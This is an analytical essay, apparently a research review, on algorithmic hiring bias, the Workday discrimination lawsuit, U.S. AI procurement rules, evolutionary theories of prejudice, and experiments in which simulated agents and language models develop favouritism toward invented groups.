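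Decisions vary from judge to judge and from day to day. In New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth. Other studies that Ludwig and Mullainathan cite found that a 10-degree rise in outdoor temperature made immigration judges 7% less likely to rule for an applicant, and that judges in Louisiana gave sentences about 6% longer after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The effect of the loss was larger among judges who had studied at the university.

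A conventional risk tool gives the same file the same score every time. Similar defendants therefore no longer get different scores by chance, which removes one kind of unfairness, but the scores can still be consistently wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan accept that some tools have been no more accurate than judges and that others have discriminated. They blame bad design, and conclude that it is "easier to improve fragile algorithms than fallible decision-makers". They also stress that a judge usually makes the final decision. If strict and lenient judges respond differently to the same score, some of the inconsistency returns.

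Consistency can be especially harmful when many employers use the same program. Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten firms, and each firm's recruiter independently has a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting her. The chance that all ten reject her is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. If the firms all use one program that wrongly rejects half of qualified applicants and treats her the same way each time, the chance is one in two.

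Qualified applicants receive an average of five wrongful rejections in both cases. With the program, half the applicants get none and the other half get ten. Human recruiters fall between the two cases, because they often share prejudices and so don't err independently.

Workday is large enough that this could matter. More than 356 million applications went through its recruiting software in 2024, and employers made more than 27 million job offers, according to the plaintiffs' figures in BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

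Workday denies that one program is responsible for the rejections. In court filings from November 2026, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it says that two companies built the three disputed features using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday also says that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that the plaintiffs reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

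That comparison is weak evidence for either side. The 2024 figures work out to roughly one offer per 13 applications, so most applications fail whoever screens them. A small group of applicants could easily report similar results from both sets of employers even if the features made rejection somewhat more likely.

A mistake in a shared program is also easier to fix, since one change by the vendor could help applicants at thousands of firms. Whether applicants benefit depends on how quickly someone finds the mistake and whether the vendor has a reason to fix it.

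### Who decides what counts as corrected

The Workday case may give vendors such a reason. In July 2024 the court held that Workday could be liable under federal law as an "agent" of the employers that use its software, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the company must also face claims under California law, even from people who live and applied for jobs elsewhere, because it allegedly runs the screening from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, explain that Workday can be directly liable for its part in the screening even if its customers are not. This puts legal pressure on the company that could change the software for everyone.

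Lin also let one plaintiff argue that the tools use signs such as medical leave as proxies for illness. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She has not found that the software discriminates against anyone. In September the plaintiffs asked her to let them sue on behalf of much larger groups of applicants. On November 10 Workday asked her to refuse and to break up the existing group in the age claim. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

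The two sides also disagree about what would count as fair. The remaining claims rely on "disparate impact", the American legal term for a practice that looks neutral but falls more heavily on a protected group. Lin had earlier rejected claims that Workday meant to discriminate. Workday's defence is based on equal treatment. It says its tools use only job qualifications, not traits such as race or age. But a qualification can be a proxy for such a trait. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and the plaintiffs argue that this could have revealed his race. A paired audit that changed only his name could find no bias in the software even if Black applicants still did worse overall.

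In April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact, the plaintiffs' standard, to enforce civil rights law. Mobley can still rely on it in his lawsuit, but a federal auditor following the order would not look for the kind of bias he alleges.

Three months later Trump signed another order, which restricts the language models that federal agencies may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an ideology that distorts AI, and gives the example of an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. Its definition of that ideology includes discriminating by race or sex, distorting facts about either, manipulating how models represent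 them, and using concepts such as "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

The order therefore counts some corrections as biases. If a model shows almost only women when asked for pictures of nurses, a developer might retrain it to show more men. This would reduce a stereotype, but an official could call it manipulating representation. A developer who stopped a model from marking down Black applicants would have a stronger case, because the order also condemns racial discrimination.

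The order is still in effect. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts and update their purchasing rules by March 2026. This guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon issued its own purchasing guidance based on the principles.

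Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests, including tests that compare answers to paired questions on political topics. These comparisons are much like paired audits, but they vary politics instead of race or sex. Vendors can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing the ideological judgments they have built in, such as by publishing the standing instructions they give a model. This disclosure fits the hope of Kleinberg and his co-authors that software would bring disputes about values into the open.

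In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed contract terms that would have let officials test a model for bias without revealing their methods, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). This could have made the government's own tests harder to examine, and a vendor whose model failed could have lost its contract. After companies objected, a June draft required officials to give a vendor enough information to understand and fix the problem, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Vendors would not have to reveal their source code or the model's internal numbers.

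Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still objected to the GSA's June draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". Around the start of October, the GSA issued a clause for immediate use that incorporated some of the public comments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

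## Is human prejudice a product of evolution?

Dietrich's argument, unlike Mullainathan's, depends on evolution having caused much of human prejudice. Evidence on this comes from experiments on how readily people favour a group, models of how that readiness could have evolved, and comparisons between societies.

### Favouring a group that means nothing

Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, tried to remove every ordinary reason for discrimination, such as self-interest or an old grudge, to see whether people would still discriminate. Their first subjects were 64 boys aged 14 and 15 from one school in Bristol, according to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, describe the procedure. The boys guessed how many dots were on a screen or said whether they preferred paintings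 by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then assigned each boy to a group at random and told him privately which group he was in, as if his answers had decided it.

Each boy then divided money between other boys, knowing only which group each one was in. He could not give himself any, and he had to pick from a table of paired amounts. One table ran from 7 points for his own group and 1 for the other, through 13 for each, to 19 for his own group and 25 for the other. The last pair gave both groups the most. A boy who chose 12 and 11 instead gave his own group 7 fewer points to keep it one point ahead. The boys consistently favoured their own group, even when this reduced the total, though fairness also influenced them and they rarely chose the most extreme option.

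Psychologists have repeated this result many times. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, sorted 1,850 people by how they perceived colours, and found favouritism that varied substantially between countries and was linked to greater uncertainty in a society. Pechar and Kranton (2017), in *Moderators of Intergroup Discrimination in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, reviewed experiments going back to 1970 and found that reminders of loyalty or competition tended to increase discrimination, while reminders of equality reduced it.

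Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, argues that rich social learning cannot explain the effect, because nobody has had time to learn anything about a group that has just been formed. Dunham concludes that humans have a powerful predisposition to favour their own group. But people may have learned from families and school teams, for example, that groups in general deserve loyalty, and applied that lesson to the new group. Studies of young children are useful because children have had less time to learn this, though even a four-year-old has had some time.

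The experiments have other weaknesses. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that the subjects could not consider merit, need or past favours, which people normally take into account when they share things out. Group membership was almost the only information they had, so they may have guessed that the experimenters wanted them to use it.

A boy in the Klee group also believed that the others in it shared his taste, so he may have favoured them because they were similar to him rather than because they were in his group. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, separated similarity from group membership in seven experiments with more than 1,400 people. They told participants only whether another person's dot estimate, choice of painting or coin flip matched their own, and did not mention groups. In the experiments with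 the simplest measure, participants gave 43.1% more money after a match. Ramsey cautions in his slides, *Group bias and discrimination*, that he and Deschrijver do not consider groups unimportant. Still, part of what psychologists have called loyalty to a group may be a preference for similar people.

If racism grows out of a general habit of favouring one's own group, people who show that habit more strongly should also favour their own race more. *Testing the generalizability of minimal group attitudes in minority and majority race* (Straka, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 716 American children aged four to six. The researchers assigned each child to a green or orange group, then asked how much the child liked cartoon children with stickers of each colour. The children preferred their own colour overall, but the strength of that preference was unrelated to how they rated photographs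 of children of different races. The pandemic ended the study before it reached its planned size, and measures based on a few ratings can miss a weak link. Even so, the result gives some reason to doubt that the behaviour of the boys in Bristol is a small model of racism.

Children's racial preferences also differ by race, which simple in-group favouritism would not predict. *Children's Use of Race in Their Social Judgments* reports how 655 children shared resources between a child of their own race and a child of another. White children chose their own race 56% of the time and Latine children 47%, while Black and Asian children showed no reliable preference. Status may explain the difference. Straka and colleagues cite research in which both Black and white children, in the United States and South Africa, expected white people to own nicer things. Children can learn who has more money by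 looking around them, so a preference for white people need not be inherited.

### Sorting people by race

People have to notice race before they can discriminate by it. Psychologists once thought the mind recorded a stranger's race, sex and age automatically in every situation. Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, argued that evolution could explain this for sex and age but not for race. Ancestral hunter-gatherers travelled on foot and rarely moved their homes more than 40 miles, so they would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to count as another race. Natural selection therefore cannot have prepared people to notice race.

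Those ancestors did need to know who was allied with whom. The three psychologists proposed that the mind evolved to track alliances and uses any noticeable sign that predicts them, such as dress or dialect. In a segregated society, skin colour becomes one of these signs.

To test this, they showed students photographs of eight young men from two basketball teams that had been in a fight. Each team had two Black and two white players. The students read 24 sentences from an argument between the players, such as "you were the ones that started the fight", and then had to remember who had said what. Their mistakes showed how they had sorted the men, because someone who sorts by race will confuse a Black player with another Black player more often than with a white one.

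The researchers scored the strength of sorting from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum). When all the men wore the same colour, the score was 0.67 for race and 0.31 for team. When each team had its own colour, the race score fell to 0.49 and the team score rose to 0.79. With a new set of photographs, the race score fell from 0.57 to 0.15, a level that chance could explain. Sorting by sex, which they tested with teams of men and women, changed little, from 0.91 to 0.84. The students had watched the argument for less than four minutes.

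Later studies found a smaller effect. Voorspoels, Bartlema and Vanpaemel (2014), in *Can race really be erased?*, registered their plan in advance and repeated the experiment online with 463 Americans. The drop in sorting by race, expressed as a correlation, was 0.09, compared with 0.18 and 0.28 in the original. They also mention an earlier attempt by Johnson and Cesario in which the drop was too small to distinguish from chance. Woodley of Menie, Heeney and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the “Erasing Race” Effect in the United States*, pooled nine results and found a combined effect of 0.137.

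The original experiment also had a flaw that readers missed for nearly 20 years. Pietraszewski (2021), in *The correct way to test the hypothesis that racial categorization is a*, byproduct of alliance tracking, points out that both versions had racially mixed teams, and students could work out the teams from the sentences alone. The comparison therefore tested what happens when teams get coloured shirts, not what happens when race stops predicting alliances. Pietraszewski added the missing baseline, in which the same people wore the same shirts but said nothing to suggest that there were teams. With 396 students, he obtained these scores:

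| | Sorting by race | Sorting by sex |
|---|---|---|
| No teams | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Soccer teams | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Basketball teams | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Basketball teams, shirt colours visible in the memory test | −0.07 | 0.62 |

The last row probably exaggerates the effect, because students could match a sentence to a shirt without remembering the speaker. Pietraszewski included this condition to see how much difference it made. The other rows still support the hypothesis, since mixed teams reduced sorting by race much more than sorting by sex. In *The Content of Our Cooperation, Not the Color of Our Skin*, Pietraszewski, Cosmides and Tooby (2014) found that even without a fight, cooperation across racial lines could reduce sorting by race and sometimes eliminate it.

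These experiments measure memory errors, not dislike. A recruiter could stop sorting applicants by race for an afternoon and still think worse of Black applicants the next day. Still, the results make it unlikely that people evolved a specific tendency to notice race, and so even less likely that they evolved a specific tendency to dislike other races.

### Generosity and hostility

Dietrich attributes racism to group selection but cites no source. Most biologists have been wary of group selection since the 1960s, when George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection between individuals usually overwhelms selection between groups. To see how group selection could work and why it is fragile, suppose one group has 80 altruists and 20 selfish members, and another has 20 altruists and 80 selfish members.

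| | Altruists | Children per altruist | Selfish members | Children per selfish member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80 | 1.3 | 20 | 1.4 |
| Second group | 20 | 0.7 | 80 | 0.8 |

Selfish members have more children than altruists in both groups, so the altruists' share falls in each. But the first group grows and the second shrinks, so across both groups altruists go from 100 of 200 people (50%) to 118 of 210 (56%). They keep this advantage only while the groups stay different, and lose it if people move between the groups or selfishness spreads within the first.

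In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007), the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed that war could help altruism and hostility to outsiders evolve together. Each person in their computer model is either altruistic or selfish, and either parochial, meaning hostile to outsiders, or tolerant. Altruists help their group even though it leaves them worse off. Tolerant people benefit from peaceful dealings with outsiders, and parochial people miss out on those benefits. People who are both altruistic and parochial fight for their group. Groups with more fighters tend to win, and the winners' descendants replace many of the losers.

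Under the conditions that Choi and Bowles thought likely for early humans, neither altruism nor parochialism could succeed alone, but the two could spread together. An altruist who would not fight made sacrifices to help others without winning any territory, and a selfish person who hated outsiders lost trade and contributed nothing to a war. The simulated populations tended to settle into either frequent war among parochial altruists or relative peace among tolerant, selfish people.

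This model is the best support for Dietrich's claim that kindness within a group and hostility between groups have the same origin. But it shows only that such evolution could have happened, and it requires ancestral wars to have been frequent and deadly. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg (2013) examined killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers and found that most came from personal quarrels, family disputes and similar causes rather than war. Recent foragers are an imperfect guide to ancient ones, so this finding does not settle how frequent or deadly ancestral wars were.

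Psychologists have also struggled to test whether altruism and parochialism go together in real people, because the usual games measure both at once. *How Parochialism and Altruism Shape Our Conflict Behavior* (Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, 2025) describes a way to measure them separately, which researchers tried on more than 1,100 people, including soccer fans.

Observations outside the laboratory suggest that hostility depends heavily on circumstances. *Perceived inequality and variability in the expression of parochial altruism* (2025) describes games and interviews in two Colombian communities where Afrocolombian and Emberá people live together. Favouritism varied between the communities and between individuals, and it seemed to follow beliefs about which group was in greater economic need rather than group identity itself.

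Dietrich could drop group selection and keep most of his argument, because keeping track of alliances and expecting cooperation from fellow group members would have helped individuals, whatever the effect on their groups. *Ingroup Favoritism and Outgroup Non-Cooperation in a Stag Hunt Coordination Game*, by Imagawa, Nishina and colleagues, discusses this expectation under the name bounded generalized reciprocity. On that theory, people can cooperate less with outsiders without disliking them. This gives less reason to think that humans are born to hate, though an outsider who doesn't get a job because of it is no better off than one rejected out of dislike.

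### Stepfathers

Dietrich also gives no source for the claim that having a stepfather is the best predictor of child abuse. The claim resembles a finding by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who reported that stepfathers killed young children at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. Their explanation was that parental love evolved to favour one's own offspring.

Gavin Nobes and colleagues (2019) repeated the British part of this research with newer figures. They found that the risk was about 16 times as high for young stepchildren, but about six times as high after adjusting for the father's age. Stepfathers are often young, and young men are more violent whether or not they are related to the child. Above the age of four, stepchildren faced no greater risk than other children. The remaining difference may reflect an evolved preference for kin, but it is far smaller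 than the famous figure.

Dietrich's comparison with langur monkeys is weaker still. A male langur that kills a rival's infants can mate with their mother sooner. Daly and Wilson saw men's killings of stepchildren as a rare by-product of weaker affection, not as an evolved behavior like the langurs'. Most stepfathers never harm a child. Even a large effect would reveal little about racism, since strangers of one's own race are not kin either.

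### Sexism

Sex differs from race because human ancestors met both sexes every day, and noticing sex would have helped them find mates. The high scores for sorting by sex fit this explanation. But noticing that an applicant is a woman does not make an employer reject her, so something else has to explain such rejections.

Evolutionary psychologists have mostly studied what men and women want from partners. In 1989 David Buss published a survey of 37 cultures in which women generally cared more than men about a partner's earning prospects, while men cared more about youth and looks. Buss argued that women benefited from partners with resources because pregnancy and nursing make having children more demanding for them. Others have argued that men evolved to compete for status and to control women's sexual behaviour. These theories might explain jealousy or some kinds of harassment. Explaining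 discrimination against women in hiring would require a further assumption, perhaps that men want to keep high-status jobs for themselves. That assumption would not easily explain why women also discriminate against women.

Social role theory, which the psychologist Alice Eagly developed with Wendy Wood, holds that people form beliefs about men and women from the work they see them do. If women do most of the child care and men hold most of the senior jobs, people conclude that women are naturally caring and men naturally assertive. An employer who wants an assertive manager then thinks a woman is less suitable. Wood and Eagly trace the division of labour partly to biology, since men are on average larger and stronger and only women bear and nurse children. In their account, evolution produced these physical differences, and societies developed beliefs about men's and women's minds from them.

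In 1999 Eagly and Wood reanalysed Buss's data and found that some differences in what men and women wanted were smaller in countries where women had more power. This fits their theory, because women who can earn their own money have less need of a partner's. But Kathryn Walter and colleagues (2020) surveyed more than 14,000 people in 45 countries and found the same average differences as Buss, and equality between the sexes did not reliably predict the size of most of them. The evidence on mate preferences therefore favours the evolutionary account more than Eagly and Wood's reanalysis suggested.

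The evidence favours social roles over evolution as the source of beliefs about men's and women's abilities. Eagly and colleagues (2020) collected American opinion polls from 1946 to 2018. In 1946 only 35% of people said that men and women were equally intelligent, and most of the rest thought men were more intelligent. By 2018, 86% said the sexes were equal, and slightly more of the rest chose women than men. Genes cannot have changed that much in 72 years, but women's education and work changed greatly. The belief that women are more affectionate than men grew stronger, however, perhaps because many of the jobs women entered involve caring for people.

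### Evolved readiness and learned targets

There is much better evidence that people evolved a readiness to divide others into groups and favour their own than that they evolved a dislike of any particular group. This readiness appears in many countries and in young children, and there are plausible accounts of how it evolved. The groups people dislike, and their beliefs about those groups, change with history.

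Language is similar. Humans probably evolved to learn languages, but they learn a particular one, such as French, from the people around them. A machine can learn French from books without that evolution. If the content of racism is cultural, a machine can learn that from books too. Dietrich already accepts that the part of racism that writing can convey, which groups people hate, is a matter of "historical accident".

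A language model can absorb the associations in its training text without any readiness to take sides, whereas a person without that readiness might read many slurs and be unaffected.

Dietrich would reply that the readiness itself is the deeper problem, since he considers the tendency to dislike outsiders "part of your genetic make-up". If a society got rid of racism, people would still be ready to pick out some other group, as the boys in Bristol did on the basis of only dots and paintings. A machine that had merely learned a list of dislikes might be easier to correct, because its builders could remove the items and it would have no tendency to add new ones.

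That advantage is real but narrower than Dietrich claimed. The applicants whom employers turn away today mostly suffer from old prejudices, which records and books already contain. People will keep writing new ones into the text that later machines learn from. The alliance experiments also suggest that people's readiness is more flexible than Dietrich thinks, because mixed teams weakened sorting by race within minutes, at least in the laboratory. The reply assumes that a machine will not start dividing the world into groups by itself, which only experiments on machines can test.

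## Do machines form group prejudices of their own?

Machines can come to treat groups differently even when nothing has been written about those groups. Researchers test this by inventing groups, so that the training data cannot contain stereotypes about them, and observing how simulated populations and language models treat their members. Because the experimenters supply the groups, these tests don't establish whether a machine would divide people into groups unprompted.

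### Populations that copy success

Whitaker, Colombo and Rand (2018), in *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, simulated 100 very simple programs, or agents, that repeatedly decided whether to help one another. When one agent helped another, the giver lost 0.7 points for every point the other gained. Agents did not have to return favours, but they built a reputation by helping and lost it by refusing to help an agent whose reputation was equal or better. The rule that came to dominate was to help any agent whose reputation was at least as good as one's own.

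Each agent has a fixed trait, comparable to a nationality, and a prejudice level of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Agents that share both form a group. When an agent with prejudice level α meets an outsider, it multiplies the outsider's reputation by 1 − α. For example, an unprejudiced agent with a reputation of 3 helps an outsider with a reputation of 4. With a prejudice level of 0.5, the same agent treats the outsider's reputation as 2 and refuses. Refusing lowers its standing in the wider population but not in its own group, whose members discount outsiders in the same way.

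After every 5,000 encounters, some agents replace their strategy with another agent's, and they are more likely to copy one that has earned a lot. Random changes occur 1% of the time. In the first simulation, agents started with no prejudice and could also evolve preferences about whom to deal with and whom to copy. Prejudice and helping both emerged within 10,000 rounds of copying, but agents mostly helped members of their own group. Prejudiced agents kept what they would have given to outsiders who might never help them, while unprejudiced agents continued giving to groups that gave nothing back.

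Whitaker and colleagues then fixed how often agents dealt with outsiders and how often they copied them. Prejudice stayed low when nine encounters in ten were with outsiders, because an agent that refused them lost the reputation it needed to get their help. Letting agents copy successful agents from the whole population, instead of only their own group, also reduced prejudice. Unequal group sizes increased it: when 90 agents had one trait and 10 had another, prejudice took hold first among the 10, because a successful strategy spreads faster in a small group, and the majority then copied it. A population that started out fully prejudiced became less so only when agents dealt almost entirely with outsiders, and the drop was larger when there were more traits.

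This model is better evidence that contact with outsiders reduces prejudice than that isolation increases it. If the random changes pick the five levels of prejudice equally often, average prejudice would drift to 0.5 even if it had no effect on anyone's payoff, because levels cannot go below zero. The average was only a little higher, at 0.6 to 0.7, where agents mostly dealt with and copied their own group. It could stay below 0.1 where they mostly dealt with outsiders.

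Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod (2006) had found similar favouritism among simulated agents in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism*. Their agents live on a grid, have one of four colours, and follow one rule for whether to help neighbours of their own colour and another for whether to help the rest. Helping a neighbour slightly lowers an agent's chance of having offspring and raises the neighbour's chance by three times as much. After 2,000 rounds, about 76% of agents helped only their own colour, compared with the 25% expected if selection had played no part. Offspring settle next to their parents, so a neighbour of the same colour is often a relative, and the favouritism works partly like the preference for kin that Hamilton described.

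These agents discriminated without having read anything people wrote. But they copied successful agents, which is a kind of selection, so both sides of the dispute can use the result. Dietrich blames evolution for prejudice, and these agents became prejudiced through something like evolution. On his view, a machine that never competes to have its strategy copied would escape prejudice. His critics can answer that selection needs neither genes nor ancestors. If companies copy whichever program earns the most, machines undergo selection too, as Hall expects. Discrimination would then spread wherever it is advantageous, as refusing outsiders often is in the simulation by Whitaker and colleagues.

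### Sorting villagers into jobs

Language models can discriminate between invented groups without any selection of this kind. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models play a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The player advises the mayor of Toma City, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, a job opens and one person from each village applies. The player picks one, learns at once whether that person suited the job, and earns a point if they did.

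The jobs fall into four classes, which include lawyers, doctors, childcare aides and janitors. The player knows only which village each applicant comes from. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding at every job, so the villages do not differ, but the player does not know this.

Wu and colleagues measured how far players sorted the villages into different jobs with a stratification index. Let p₁ to p₄ be the shares of a village's hires that fall in each class. The entropy of those shares is

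H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄)

A village's entropy is 2 when its hires are spread evenly across the classes and 0 when they all fall in one. The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four villages, so 0 means no sorting and 2 means complete sorting. The index would be 0.64 if every village got seven of its ten jobs in one class and one in each of the others, and 1.53 if every village got nine in one class and one in another.

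| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random choice scores above zero because about ten hires per village rarely spread out evenly. People sorted the villages much more than random choice would, and afterwards they rated some villages as more competent or caring than others. The models sorted more than people did. They did the same when Wu and colleagues replaced the jobs with cities for refugees or training camps for conscripts, and removed the points.

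The models mostly sorted the villages differently from one game to the next, so they seem to have formed their preferences during play. Wu and colleagues also gave models single vacancies with no earlier rounds and calculated the index from 400 such decisions for each model. It ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Random choice would score only about 0.02 over 400 decisions, because chance differences even out. The researchers describe the models' scores as well below random choice, but their figure for random choice comes from games of 40 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.23 when it answered directly, and it also repeated its pattern from game to game more than the others, so it may have started with a slight leaning.

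When the researchers replaced the villages with real racial groups and used stereotyped jobs, the two models they tested still sorted people strongly, but in much the same way each time. Those patterns probably came from training.

Newer and larger models sorted the villages more than older and smaller ones. Claude Sonnet 4's index was more than eight times that of Claude 3 Haiku. Models that did well on BBQ, a standard test for stereotyped answers, tended to do badly in the hiring game. A company that chose its model by such a test could therefore get one that forms new preferences more quickly. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 both date from 2025, and current models may behave differently.

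### Too little exploration

Wu and colleagues explain the sorting as a failure to explore. Anyone who chooses repeatedly between uncertain options has to balance trying options to learn about them (exploring) against sticking with what has worked (exploiting). Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021), in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, had already proposed that human stereotypes can arise this way, because choices that each make sense at the time can still leave someone with false beliefs about whole groups.

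A very simple learner shows how strong the effect can be. It fills the first job in a class at random and then keeps hiring from the same village until someone fails. A game has about ten jobs in each class. One village gets all ten if the first nine hires succeed, and the chance of that is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

If the learner chose at random every time, the chance that all nine later hires matched the first would be (1/4)⁹, or about 4 in a million.

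Both methods earn the same number of points on average, because every village succeeds 90% of the time. The learner that sticks with one village therefore gets no signal that anything is wrong. This harms the other villages, since one that supplied no lawyers early on may never supply any.

A false impression from early bad luck is harder to correct than one from early good luck. A manager who thinks too highly of the Tufa will keep hiring them and see some of them fail, but a manager whose only Reku janitor failed may never hire another, and so never find out that the Reku are as good as anyone. Real employers' records also don't show how the people they turned away would have performed.

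It is less clear that the models came to believe anything false about the villages. Sticking with a village that has done well is reasonable even for someone who thinks the villages are probably equal. Wu and colleagues questioned two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, after a version of the experiment in which the villages really differed. Each village was best at one class of job, succeeding 90% of the time, while the others succeeded at that class 85%, 80% and 75% of the time. When asked which village was best at a given job, the models were right 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no difference.

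That is a weak test of the models, though. Even a player who spread the jobs evenly would have seen only two or three people from each village in each class, or five in the longer version. Nobody could reliably tell 90% from 85% on that evidence. The models did give firm answers on almost no evidence, but they were asked to name a village.

The models treated the four job applicants unequally, whatever the reason. The applicants differed only in where they came from, and the models chose between them on that basis.

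### What reduced the sorting

The simplest remedies did little. Asking the models to reason before answering usually lowered the index slightly, often by an amount that chance could explain. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, clearly affected only one of the four models Wu and colleagues tried, and that model still sorted more than people did.

Making success rare helped more, because when only 10% of hires succeeded, the models had to keep trying other villages. The simple learner would do the same, since its chance of giving one village all ten jobs would fall from 39% to one in a billion. Most models still sorted more than random choice would, and an employer cannot deliberately make good hires rarer. With more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o's index was 0.82 when it answered directly, compared with 0.84 for people in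 the original game.

In the refugee version, the researchers also gave the models more information about each person. Adding age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. But the index only measures sorting by ethnic group. The models may have started discriminating by age instead, sending older people to one region and younger people to another.

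Telling the models to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, worked for some of them. Paying for variety worked for nearly all. Wu and colleagues offered a bonus of

1/(1 + n)

for each hire, where n is the number of people from the same village whom the model had already hired for that class of job. Ten hires from one village would earn a total bonus of about 2.9, while ten hires spread as evenly as possible over four villages would earn about 6.7. With this bonus, most models sorted less than random choice and less than people with the same bonus. Gemini 2.5 Flash still sorted heavily.

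The bonus works by changing the objective, much as a new target fixed the hospital program. But it pursues equal outcomes by making an applicant's village a reason to hire or reject them. It can also lower the number of successful hires when groups really differ, for instance because one has had less schooling. Choosing at random between applicants with equal records would avoid both problems in Toma City, but real applicants rarely have equal records.

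A model that assesses each application separately, with no memory of earlier hires, cannot build up a preference this way. The risk applies to systems that record how their choices turned out and to those whose owners retrain them on the results.

### Labels and observed behaviour

The hiring models did not belong to any village, so their sorting was not in-group favouritism. To study favouritism, researchers have put models into groups, as Tajfel did with the boys in Bristol. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models. Each society had eight copies of one model, split into two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent split ten points between one member of its own group and one outsider, and read a log of what others had given. Chen then used a separate set of decisions to measure each agent's favouritism,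 calculated as the points it gave the insider minus the points it gave the outsider.

Earlier experiments of this kind let agents give points away without giving up any of their own. Chen compared that setup with one in which agents could keep points. In the earlier setup, group labels alone had a large effect on most models. GPT-4.1-mini, given only the labels, gave its own group 6.2 points more than the other group. When it could keep points, the difference was 1.8 points. Across the 12 models with a strong label effect, the median effect fell from about 6 points to about 2.

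Part of that fall occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer to give away. In one check, GPT-4.1-mini kept about four points and the label effect was 2.6, so it gave roughly 4.3 points to the insider and 1.7 to the outsider. The insider still got about 70% of what the agent gave, compared with about 80% in the free version. Tajfel's boys couldn't give themselves money either, so the free version is closer to his experiment.

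Seeing how others behaved affected the agents more in the version where they gave away their own points. After ten rounds of play, GPT-4.1-mini's favouritism rose by another 3.8 points, and most models also favoured strangers who carried their own group's label. The 3.8-point rise has a similar weakness, since agents became more generous after playing together. An agent that always gave 80% to the insider would show a gap of 2.4 points if it gave away four points and 5.4 if it gave away nine, even though its bias hadn't changed.

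In the next experiment, Chen replaced the real log with scripted ones and changed only how the agents in them had behaved. When everyone in the log had split the points evenly, favouritism was close to zero. When the agent's own group had favoured the other group, all 18 models did the same, a reversal that extra generosity cannot explain. Chen concludes that the agents have no fixed loyalty to their group and copy the behaviour they observe.

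| Model | Effect of label, free | Effect of label, costly | Added by real play, costly | Favouritism after a log in which each group favoured itself | Favouritism after a log in which the agent's group favoured the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 6.0 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
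| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

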